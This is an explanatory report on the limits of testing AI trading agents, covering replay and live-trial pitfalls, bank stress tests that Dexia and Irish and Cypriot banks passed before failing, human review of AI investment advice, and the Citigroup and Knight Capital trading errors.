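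Short trials can reveal more about an agent's process than about its returns, which take much longer to become meaningful. Every decision is an observation, so a few weeks may be enough to reveal malformed answers, wrong order sizes, excessive trading and mismatches between the agent's analysis and its orders.

### What a replay leaves out

Trading costs depend on turnover, the value of all trades divided by the value of the portfolio. As a share of the portfolio,

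annual cost = rebalances per year × turnover per rebalance × cost per dollar traded

In the earlier example, trading $2,000 of a $10,000 portfolio, a turnover of 20 per cent, cost $3 at PortBench's rate of 15 basis points. An investor who trades that much every month pays $36 a year, or 0.36 per cent of the portfolio. An agent that trades that much every trading day costs its owner $756 a year, or 7.6 per cent, which could wipe out a good year's gain.

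Turnover can also erase the profit from a genuine signal. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of headlines, and the scores had a weak but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns. But 82 per cent of the top-ranked stocks changed each day, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points per side would have eliminated the difference in returns between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups. Selling and replacing 82 per cent of a $10,000 holding in the top-ranked stocks requires $16,400 of trades a day. At 2.7 basis points, that costs $4.43 a day, or about $1,100 a year. At PortBench's 15 basis points, it would cost about $6,200 a year.

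Qu and Chen cite an audit of 77 studies of trading with language models. Only one of the 19 that the audit classed as primary closed-loop studies reported an explicit model of trading costs.

A fixed rate also misses the rise in costs when markets are under strain. Wang's simulation charges 5 basis points plus a tenth of the gap between one day's close and the next day's open. A gap of 0.5 per cent makes that 10 basis points, while a 5 per cent gap, as in a crash, makes it 55. A further charge covers market impact, the movement in price that an order itself causes:

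impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

For a stock with daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the average daily volume costs another 20 basis points. If volatility triples, so does that cost. Even this formula assumes that somebody will take the other side of the trade. In a thin market an order may fill only in part or not at all, so a replay that fills every order at the closing price may record sales that could not have happened. Paper trading has some of the same weakness, because simulated orders do not move real prices.

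Delays matter most after news. Wang followed ten large stocks through 2026 and found that prices moved 0.40 per cent in the direction of earnings and forecast news within about an hour. If an agent traded after that hour and held until the next day's close, its average return after costs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A live feed can also freeze and leave the model trading on an old price, whereas the price files in a replay are complete before the test starts.

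Models also sometimes return invalid decisions. This happened in 21 of 1,080 trading decisions in DeepFund (about 2 per cent), and the software treated them as instructions to hold, which is costly on a day when the agent should have sold.

The same prompt can also produce different answers. In Wang's tests, two runs with the same model and market but different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in a run) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Setting a model to choose its most probable wording does not fully solve this. Qu and Chen cite a benchmark in which agents still switched between actions under such settings. A single backtest shows only one of many possible results, so a fair test requires running the same system several times and reporting the worst run along with the average.

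### Many agents in the same trades

A backtest usually assumes the agent is the only new trader in the market, but thousands of people may use the same model, or models that respond to the same signals. All five of Wang's models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with favourable news, and they tended to sell the stocks furthest below their highs of the past year.

Suppose one agent orders 0.01 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, and the stock's daily volatility is 2 per cent. The impact formula gives 2 basis points, which the agent's backtest deducts. That deduction is correct if the agent trades alone. But if 100 agents send the same order at the same opening, together they trade 1 per cent of the volume, and the impact is 20 basis points for everyone.

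Agents selling together are more dangerous in live trading than in a replay. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents cut their share in stocks from 69 to 14 per cent during the crash, but their sales could not affect the recorded prices. If such agents had held a large part of the market, their sales would have pushed prices lower and perhaps triggered further sales by other agents with loss limits. An investor's drawdown could then be larger than any in the replay.

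It is unclear how likely this is. Wang's models all received the same basic prompt and the same ready-made news scores, which would make their choices more alike. Real users write different prompts, trade at different times and hold different assets, and random variation between seeds also makes agents' choices differ. But a popular trading app could give every customer the same prompt and schedule. None of these trials measured the effect in a real market.

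### Live records and rare crises

Live trading largely removes leakage, because no training text can contain future prices, but a live trial can't be repeated. Wang points out that nobody can rerun LiveTradeBench's 50-day trial for a new model, and two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days.

A live trial also shows how a portfolio handles a crisis only if one occurs during the trial. PortBench has three stress windows in 11 years of data, or about one every 3.7 years. If crises arrived at random at that rate, a four-week trial would have a 2 per cent chance of including the start of one, and a one-year trial a 24 per cent chance. A trial would have to run for 11 years to have a 95 per cent chance, and the provider would have replaced the model long before then. DeepFund happened to run during the tariff shock of April 2025, so its results are more informative than those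 from a quiet month would have been, but they cover only one shock.

Replay therefore remains necessary for testing crises, but testers need to reduce the model's knowledge of what happened. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary language models with a family whose training data effectively stop in January 2020. Such a model can be tested on the COVID crash and the 2022 decline without either being in its training data. The results would apply to that older model, however, so an investor who plans to use a newer one would still need to test it in a live trial.

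## Banks that passed official stress tests and then failed

The longest record of passed stress tests followed by real crises comes from bank supervision. A supervisor's test asks how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors measure it as

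capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

where each loan or security counts for more or less according to its risk. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50. A bank passes if its ratio stays above a set mark, much as a portfolio passes PortBench's gate if its drawdown stays within a limit.

### Dexia, July to October 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian group that lent mainly to local authorities, had already needed a government rescue in 2008. In 2011 it was one of the 90 banks in the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The adverse scenario put GDP 4 percentage points below forecast. The pass mark was a Core Tier 1 ratio of 5 per cent, which counts only the highest-quality capital, and eight banks fell below it. The Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* shows Dexia's ratio falling from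 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still more than twice the pass mark.

The authority published these results on 15 July. On 20 October, 14 weeks later, the Belgian state bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the rest of the group was on its way to being wound down.

Government bonds were the obvious weak point. The Cour des comptes' *Dexia* (2013), a report by the French state auditor, counts €21 billion of Italian, Greek, Portuguese, Spanish and Irish government bonds at Dexia in June 2011. Relative to capital, that was the most of any large bank in its comparison. The previous European test, in 2010, had applied losses only to government bonds in the trading book, which holds securities for sale. Dexia kept most of its bonds in the banking book, which holds assets a bank means to keep. The 2011 test closed that gap by making banks set aside at least the expected loss:

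expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default

For the lowest-rated bonds this came to 36.15% × 40%, or about 14.5 per cent. The scenario did not include an actual default, in line with the EU's commitment to prevent one. In February 2012 euro-area finance ministers agreed to cut Greek debt by 53.5 per cent. Dexia held about €4 billion of Greek bonds, on which a 14.5 per cent loss is €0.6 billion and a 53.5 per cent loss is €2.1 billion. The difference is serious, but too small to explain Dexia's collapse.

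Dexia ran out of cash while it still had capital. It financed long loans with short-term borrowing that it had to keep renewing, which stood at €96 billion in early 2011. Rating agencies put the bank under review that spring, and over the summer it lost €22 billion of unsecured short-term funding. The European Banking Authority's stress test could not detect this risk because its scenario assumed that banks would pay more interest but keep their lenders. The authority did warn in its report that a worsening debt crisis could affect the availability of funding as well as its price.

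Dexia's other drain on cash came from a fall in interest rates, whereas the stress test had modelled a rise. The bank used interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed for variable interest payments, to protect its fixed-rate loans against rising rates. When rates fell, the swaps lost value and the other parties demanded collateral. The loans gained value, but that brought in no cash. By early October Dexia had to post more than €46 billion in collateral, and each further fall of 0.1 percentage points in rates required another €1.2 billion.

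In the test's scenario, short-term rates rose by 1.25 points and long-term government yields by 0.75, as ForexLive's *Tests Will Apply A More Restrictive Definition Of Core Tier 1 Capital* reported beforehand. If swap rates had also risen by 0.75 points, Dexia would have got back about €9 billion of collateral. Instead, investors rushed into German government bonds and long-term rates fell. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014) puts the extra collateral Dexia needed that summer at €5 billion to €20 billion.

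On 3 October the rating agency Moody's announced another review of Dexia, and depositors began to withdraw their money. The Cour des comptes reports withdrawals of more than €4 billion in a week, while the European Commission reports several hundred million euros for almost the same days. Both figures are small compared with what professional lenders had already withdrawn. By then Dexia needed €15 billion to €20 billion overnight and was short of securities that the European Central Bank would accept as collateral.

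A stress test that leaves out funding can also be wrong about capital. Dexia had plenty of capital when it was tested, so the result was arguably right for what the test measured. But the break-up then destroyed capital. Dexia lost €4.0 billion on the sale of its Belgian bank, part of a total loss of €11.6 billion for 2011.

Dexia had also passed in 2010, but the second pass added little evidence because the two tests were far from independent. MFSA's *Specification and Results of the EBA EU-Wide Stress Test* (2011) describes the 2011 scenario as similar to those of 2009 and 2010. The passes may even have done harm, since the Cour des comptes found that the results reassured the company, the governments and the European Commission that Dexia could bear a worsening of the debt crisis.

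### Irish and Cypriot banks

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) covers 91 banks. Seven fell below the pass mark, a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6 per cent, which used a relatively loose definition of capital. The committee stated that it had not directly tested liquidity, a bank's ability to make payments when they are due.

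Allied Irish Banks (AIB) finished the stress test with a capital ratio of 6.5 per cent, €352 million above the pass mark, according to its *CEBS Stress Test* (2010). Bank of Ireland reported 7.1 per cent and a margin of €933 million. Four months later, on 28 November, the Central Bank of Ireland calculated that AIB still had to raise €9.8 billion and Bank of Ireland €2.2 billion, according to its *Press Releases July* (2010), which covers the second half of that year.

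Much of this gap came from a stricter standard. The Irish supervisor had raised its target ratio from 8 to 12 per cent and also counted losses on further loans that the banks were to transfer to a state agency. This only partly defends the European test, because AIB had known since March that it needed €7.4 billion of new equity. When it passed in July, its own supervisor already considered it badly short of capital.

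In the adverse scenario, before an added shock to government debt, AIB's capital fell by 38 per cent, from €8.5 billion to €5.3 billion. Its capital ratio still rose from 7.0 to 7.2 per cent, because its risk-weighted assets fell by 39 per cent, from €121.6 billion to €73.8 billion. The test allowed for restructuring plans and asset sales already announced, which probably accounts for most of the fall in assets. Measured against the original assets, the remaining capital would have been 4.4 per cent, below the 6 per cent needed to pass. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) adds that national supervisors had defined the 6 per cent mark inconsistently and that it was considered too easy to pass.

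The 2011 test was much harsher on Ireland. In the adverse scenario, the combined capital ratio of its three tested banks was −0.1 per cent without new capital and 9.8 per cent with the capital that was being injected at the time.

The Greek default that the 2011 test left out directly reduced Cypriot banks' capital. Marfin Popular Bank passed the test with a capital ratio of 5.3 per cent, but only because the test counted new capital, and Bank of Cyprus passed with 6.2 per cent. Cypriot banks held €5.9 billion of Greek government debt, about 6 per cent of the total held by the tested banks. A 14.5 per cent loss on that debt would be €0.9 billion, and a 53.5 per cent loss would be €3.2 billion. In March 2013 Cyprus closed Marfin Popular, by then called Cyprus Popular Bank, and imposed losses on large depositors at Bank of Cyprus. Bad loans in Greece and Cyprus had added to the banks' losses.

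### What supervisors changed

The Irish supervisor ordered independent checks of the banks' loans and data, and added a separate review of their funding. The European authority first raised the pass mark. In December 2011 it asked banks to reach a capital ratio of 9 per cent by the following June and to hold a temporary buffer against falls in government bonds. Dexia Bank Belgium (2011), which the Belgian state had bought seven weeks earlier, announced that it met both criteria. The test used figures from 30 September, in the middle of the group's funding crisis. The parent group would also have passed a 9 per cent test in July, when its result was 10.4 per cent.

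A liquidity rule was a better answer to Dexia's problem. The international liquidity coverage ratio, which the EU phased in from 2015, requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It also covers collateral calls on derivatives, but the international standard estimates these from the largest 30-day movement of the past two years, so it still relies on a short period of history.

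The authority later dropped the pass mark. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests* reports that the 2016 exercise, which covered 51 banks, avoided the terms pass and fail. The newspaper still compared AIB's ratio, which fell to 4.3 per cent, with the 5.5 per cent that markets and regulators would normally expect. Later European exercises have also had no pass mark, and supervisors use the results when they set capital guidance for each bank. For 2026 the European Central Bank also planned a reverse test, in which each bank starts from a large loss of capital and looks for geopolitical events that could cause it. This makes it harder to leave out the shock that matters, but the bank still has to think of that shock.

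Since 2020 the US Federal Reserve has used its stress test to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. This part, the stress capital buffer, is at least 2.5 per cent and rises with the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comment on its scenarios. Outsiders could then find errors, but banks could also adjust their holdings to suit the test, just as a developer can rewrite a language model's prompt until the portfolio it generates passes.

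### The case for testing

The first big US test, in 2009, is the best argument for stress testing. Regulators examined 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from private investors. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later called the exercise one of the critical turning points of the crisis. The effect of the test is hard to separate from that of the Treasury's promise, but the results gave investors loss estimates when they distrusted the banks' own.

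Tests can also prompt banks to act before the results come out. Between January and April 2011 the European banks raised about €50 billion, partly to prepare for the July test. The European Banking Authority calculated that 20 banks would have fallen short by a total of €26.8 billion without this money, whereas only eight fell short with it, by a total of €2.5 billion. The authority also wanted action from banks that had capital ratios only just above 5 per cent and held a lot of risky government debt. Dexia's ratio was too high for it to be in either group.

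The data published with the 2011 stress test were more useful than the passing grade. The auditor used those data to compare Dexia's government bonds with other banks', so an investor could have seen in July how exposed Dexia was.

### From bank capital to portfolio drawdown

A portfolio replay avoids some of these faults. It uses recorded prices, so nobody has to estimate losses. If it values every holding at market prices, a banking book can't hide losses on bad bonds. That problem would return if the portfolio held a private-loan fund that reports its value once a quarter.

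The funding problem also disappears for an investor who has borrowed nothing, unless the portfolio includes derivatives. No lender can call in money from the 50/30/20 portfolio of stocks, bonds and cash, so its owner can wait out a fall. But suppose an agent protects the $5,000 stock fund by selling index futures, and this position loses a dollar for every dollar the fund gains. If shares rise 40 per cent, the fund gains $2,000 and the futures lose $2,000. The portfolio is still worth $10,000, so its drawdown is zero and it passes any drawdown limit. However, the broker collects the futures losses in cash, which uses up the portfolio's $2,000, and any further rise forces a sale. Dexia's swaps worked the same way. A test of such a portfolio needs to track cash as well as value, and an investor cannot count on the support from central banks and governments that kept Dexia going.

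Stress tests of portfolios generated by language models have the same problem of missing scenarios. A wide margin in the tested crises is reassuring only about similar crises, as Dexia's 10.4 per cent capital ratio showed. Reviewers can avoid one of the mistakes of the 2011 stress test with little extra work by running each shock in both directions, with rates falling as well as rising.

Stress tests also suit banks better than AI agents because banks change their holdings more slowly. The European tests assumed that balance sheets would stay largely fixed, which is roughly true of a bank over a few months. Dexia took a year and a half to cut its holdings of southern European and Irish government bonds by 19 per cent. An agent can replace every holding in a day, so by the time a crisis comes it may hold a different portfolio from the one that passed the test.

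## What human reviewers catch and miss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. The trader then clicked past 711 warnings and a final confirmation screen. Software blocked most of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. Anyone who approves an AI agent's orders has much the same task as that trader had at the warning screen, and an agent that can replace a whole portfolio in a day will produce many orders to approve.

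### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

The trader was hedging part of a client's trade. A tool that traders used to build baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for a basket's value and its number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created 349 share orders worth some $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

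The trader did check the size. The field the trader looked at multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software had substituted −1. It therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. A small investor could make the same mistake by typing 1,000 into the box for shares when trying to buy $1,000 of a fund priced at $100 a share. The order would be for $100,000, but if the price feed failed and the software used a price of 1, the screen would show $1,000.

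Next, the system listed the 711 warnings in a window that displayed 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but its message did not give the basket's value because market data was missing. The final confirmation screen showed a value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

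| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused orders on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended orders while selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders kept running until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Code therefore stopped about $418 billion, or 94 per cent of the basket. The selling algorithm also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only a small part when the trader cancelled. The London system had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

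Two monitoring teams missed the error as well. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of scheduled leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

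The trader found the mistake at 09:07 on a separate system that measured the desk's market exposure. It should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion from the client's trade, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader had missed the error on three earlier screens, but the figure on this one came from the desk's positions and could be compared with a known trade.

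Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The case cannot show how often people miss mistyped orders, because regulators do not publish notices about the ones a trader notices in time.

### What supervision added in the Spanish study

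An order 7,000 times too large is wrong whatever a reviewer thinks of the market, but errors in a language model's reasoning are harder to see. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) looked for reasoning errors in stock recommendations. Both work at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, which published the paper and noted that they alone are responsible for it.

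Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in the main Spanish index from 0 to 1. They then calculated the return of a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest. They used three prompting strategies:

- A naive query asked for scores and left the method to the model.
- A structured prompt specified six categories, such as valuation and financial health, with two measures in each and fixed weights.
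- In the third strategy, a person reviewed the structured answers one by one and had the model correct its mistakes. The paper calls this chain-of-thought reasoning, a term that usually means only that a model writes out its steps.

The errors were varied and often basic. Models mistook the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for those of Amadeus IT Group, combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, and gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. They treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although it usually means a share is cheap. One weighted score was 0.71 when it should have been 0.56. Sometimes a model kept using a wrong figure after acknowledging the mistake. Such errors became less common over the ten months but still occurred in January 2026. The paper gives no error rates, so readers cannot calculate what share the human reviewers caught.

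The table shows the average monthly return above the index, in per cent.

| Model | Naive query | Structured prompt | Structured prompt and human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 2.24 | 3.04 |

The structured prompt accounted for about 1.9 of the 2.7 points of improvement, before any human correction. Human correction was associated with another 0.8 points, while the share of stocks whose direction the models predicted correctly fell from 57.9 to 57.1 per cent.

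Even the 0.8 points may not be due to the reviewer. Correction gave the model extra rounds to rework its answer, and the study had no comparison group in which a model rechecked its own work for the same number of rounds. Corrections could also continue after the portfolio had bought its stocks on the first trading day of the month. The reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but they may have known how prices had moved since, which would be a form of look-ahead leakage. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe the supervised result as an upper bound and urge caution because ten months is a short period. Their significance tests compare each portfolio with the index, so they don't test the difference between supervised and unsupervised portfolios.

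The study is good evidence that a knowledgeable reviewer will find real errors in a model's stock analysis, but much weaker evidence about how much money correcting those errors makes.

Better source documents may replace some human review. When the models had official company filings, the monthly excess return of naive queries rose from 0.35 to about 1.0 per cent. With supervised prompts, the return fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per cent, mostly because DeepSeek often failed to read long filings to the end. The test with filings did not include Gemini, so the averages with and without filings cover different sets of models.

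### Risks that no single holding shows

An allocation can be unsuitable even if every line of it is accurate. In *Biased echoes*, published in PLOS ONE, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how imaginary investors aged 15, 30 or 50, with a low, medium or high appetite for risk, should invest $10,000. They compared the 270 answers with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets and found that the answers were riskier on all five of their measures.

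They then tried to reduce these risks by changing the prompt, using only ChatGPT. The last column of the table shows the effect of a broad instruction to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management.

| Risk | Models' portfolios | World fund | With the broad instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of equities in the US | Over 93% | 59% | About 80% |
| Concentration in a few sectors | 5% more in technology and 8% more in consumer cyclicals than the fund | – | Lower, but still above the fund |
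| Share in the three most traded stocks | Up to 28% | 9% | No significant difference from the fund |
| Share in single stocks and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% | Over 32% lower, but still above the fund |
| Yearly fees | Above the fund | – | Lower, but still above the fund |

A narrower instruction said that the investor did not want to pay management fees. It did not significantly reduce fees, and more than 48 per cent remained in active investments. A prompt asking for socially responsible investments reduced the US share but increased stock picking and concentrated the portfolio in utilities. Anyone who changes a prompt to fix one risk therefore has to check the others again.

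The tested models are old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The main tests used ChatGPT 3.5, and a repeat with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the same pattern with even stronger sector concentration. The world fund is also only one possible benchmark. An American who will spend their retirement savings in dollars may have good reasons to hold mostly US shares, so a reviewer needs a mandate to judge whether 93 per cent is too much.

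Concentration can also be hard to see in a list of holdings. Suppose a model recommends 50 per cent in a fund of large US companies, 30 per cent in a world fund and 20 per cent in Apple. The list has a world fund in it and looks fairly diversified, but the US share is

0.50 × 100 + 0.30 × 59 + 0.20 × 100 = 87.7 per cent

A reviewer who reads the three lines separately will probably miss this. Past returns would not reveal it either, because over 18 months in which technology shares did well, the Sharpe ratios of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios were not significantly different from the world fund's. About 95 per cent of the models' answers came with a disclaimer, so its presence does little to help a reviewer tell good advice from bad.

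### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount its output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experiments have found both, sometimes in the same group of people.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on the simulated result. Participants then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their choices. One was aggressive, with an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher than the other's and volatility 6.3 points higher.

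About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Eighty-one per cent of participants made changes, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation. The choice of recommendation changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios.

Adopting half of a model's recommended change is a poor way to filter out errors. Suppose an investor holds 40 per cent in stocks, a model recommends 80, and the investor settles on 60. If the recommendation was good, the investor gets only part of the benefit, and if it rested on a wrong figure, the investor has taken on half of the error. A reviewer is useful for telling these two cases apart.

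When participants compared their first portfolio with the recommendation, 27 per cent believed that their own had both a higher expected return and lower risk, but this was true of only 3 per cent. Participants with this mistaken belief made changes as large as other people's, but fewer of their changes followed the advice.

A field experiment at a large German savings bank gives little sign that professionals do better than savers. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model to predict defaults on personal loans and gave 27 experienced bankers the final say over whether to recommend each loan as an investment. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 per cent of cases. The bankers' accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a plausible range from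 about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

The bankers in the experiment had little chance to improve on the model. They saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model had used, and they finished ten loans in about ten minutes. The experiment also included 137 customers, according to HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it, although it was right on seven out of ten loans with or without the banker. In a follow-up experiment, this effect came mainly from emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. A broker that advertises human review may therefore gain its customers' confidence even if the review catches no errors.

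Explanations have mixed effects. In the pension experiment, 32 per cent of the difference carried over when participants saw only the numbers and 41 per cent when they also saw a short rationale, a gap that chance could explain. The rationale was a general paragraph about diversification and balancing stability against return, so it gave participants almost nothing to check. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI predictions and another in which clear explanations helped them improve on the AI. The Spanish researchers recommend making a model show its sources, dates and intermediate calculations, which lets a reviewer discover errors such as an earnings figure that belongs to another company.

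The pension and bank experiments did not vary time pressure or workload. In *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, an opinion piece from March 2025, Breeden argues that people who check high volumes of output become less vigilant and miss rare errors. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose 5 of 1,000 orders are faulty, and a reviewer stops 4 of them along with 2 per cent of the good ones. About 20 of the 24 refusals would be mistakes, and after enough false alarms the reviewer may start approving everything.

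A badly organised alert queue adds to the problem, as an earlier incident at Citigroup shows. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a large buy order and the matching sell order because both exceeded its size limit. The bank's monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size or urgency, or show that the two orders belonged together. Staff split the buy order and resubmitted it, but did not see the alert for the sell order until after the closing auction. According to the PRA, the bank lost $2.7 million.

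### The case against overrides

If an automated rule is sound, letting people overrule it may only make decisions worse. The best evidence comes from American courts, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding on bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

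Human monitors may intervene at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than refusing recommendations at random.

How good does a reviewer have to be? Let q be the share of proposals that are faulty, h the chance that the reviewer refuses a faulty one, and f the chance that the reviewer refuses a sound one. If refusing a faulty proposal saves L and refusing a sound one costs C, the average gain per proposal is

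q × h × L − (1 − q) × f × C

before paying for the reviewer's time. Review is worthwhile only if

h / f > (1 − q) × C / (q × L)

Suppose 2 per cent of proposals are faulty, refusing a faulty one saves $500, and refusing a sound one costs $20. The right-hand side is then 19.6 / 10, so the reviewer has to be about twice as likely to refuse a faulty proposal as a sound one. If a reviewer refuses at random, h equals f, so the refusals save money only when refusing every proposal would too, in which case nobody should be running the system.

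The court evidence is a serious warning, but it applies only partly to portfolios written by language models. Nobody has shown that the models allocate by a sound rule, and none of Wang's 91 trading runs had a return that skill could explain. The models are also inconsistent. Choi and colleagues asked two models the same pension question 100 times each, and the most common allocation came up 32 times with one model and 16 times with the other. A reviewer who rejects one of those answers is often rejecting an allocation the same model would not give if asked again.

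Some people also override well. Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events, which for an investor might include yesterday's crash. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes similar findings from other research, in which additional information helped predict the decisions of judges who did better than the algorithm, but not of those who did worse. The better judges were probably using relevant facts that the algorithm did not have.

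Most importantly, a bail override replaces one prediction with another, whereas much of a portfolio reviewer's work is checking facts. The court findings are a good reason to stop a reviewer from cutting a model's bond allocation from 30 per cent to 10 per cent because of a feeling about interest rates, but they don't justify letting through an order for the wrong company, or one for 1,000 shares when the allocation calls for 10. Reviewers should be free to refuse an allocation because of a breach of the mandate or an error they can point to, but should have much less freedom to substitute their own forecasts.

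Rejecting an order also carries risk, because the order may be a sale that would have kept the portfolio within its loss limit. Whoever sets up the review needs to decide beforehand what happens after a rejection. Options include keeping the current holdings, moving part of the money to cash or asking the model again.

### When review adds information

A reviewer needs data that did not pass through the system under review. At Citigroup, the check field repeated the number the trader had typed, and only the separate exposure system revealed the mistake. For the 50/30/20 portfolio of stocks, bonds and cash, an approver could take prices and current holdings directly from the broker, recalculate each order and compare the result with the approval screen. The model's explanation may rest on the same wrong figure, so rereading it is not an independent check.

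Reviewers also have limited time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 36 in six hours, but an agent that trades ten assets a day for each of 20 accounts produces 200 orders a day. The reviewer could instead approve each account's whole allocation, which takes 20 checks, and leave the arithmetic of individual orders to code. Breeden suggests that staff write a list of statements that must be true of every output and that a second language model check them, passing only doubtful cases to people. The statements have to be specific, because a second model interpreting a vague standard may miss the same errors as the first.

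Slowing the reviewer down at the right moment can also help. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes research on deliberate friction, which makes users think before they accept an AI's answer. An approval screen could require the approver to type in the order's expected value before showing the actual one. At Citigroup, the approver would have seen $58 million next to $196 billion. But according to the paper, many such methods depend on users knowing the limits of their own knowledge, and the pension savers' confidence in their first portfolios shows that users can misjudge those limits.

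A reviewer's competence has to be specific to the task. A reviewer who does not know that a low price-to-earnings ratio usually means a share is cheap will accept a model's lower rating of a share based on that ratio. Knowing about shares does not qualify someone to review a portfolio that includes interest-rate swaps.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and should not be penalised for using it reasonably. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares bail decisions that judges made with and without an explicit algorithmic recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame for a mistake when an algorithm had recommended the decision. An approver at a broker could have the same incentive, because agreeing with the model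 is easier to defend than refusing a trade that would have made money.

Someone also has to measure how well the review works, and planted errors show this sooner than profits, because separating skill from luck in profits takes years. A colleague can slip faulty allocations into the ordinary queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching the broker, and count how many the reviewer catches and how many sound allocations the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer catches all 59 planted errors, the miss rate for those kinds of error is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for stress windows. Planting 59 errors at two a week takes about seven months.

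## Trading systems that changed after they were tested

During those seven months the system under review may change, for example if the provider updates the language model or a developer rewords the prompt. The test result describes only the version that was tested. Two American cases, neither involving a language model, illustrate what an unnoticed change can cost.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

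Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold 397 million shares in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

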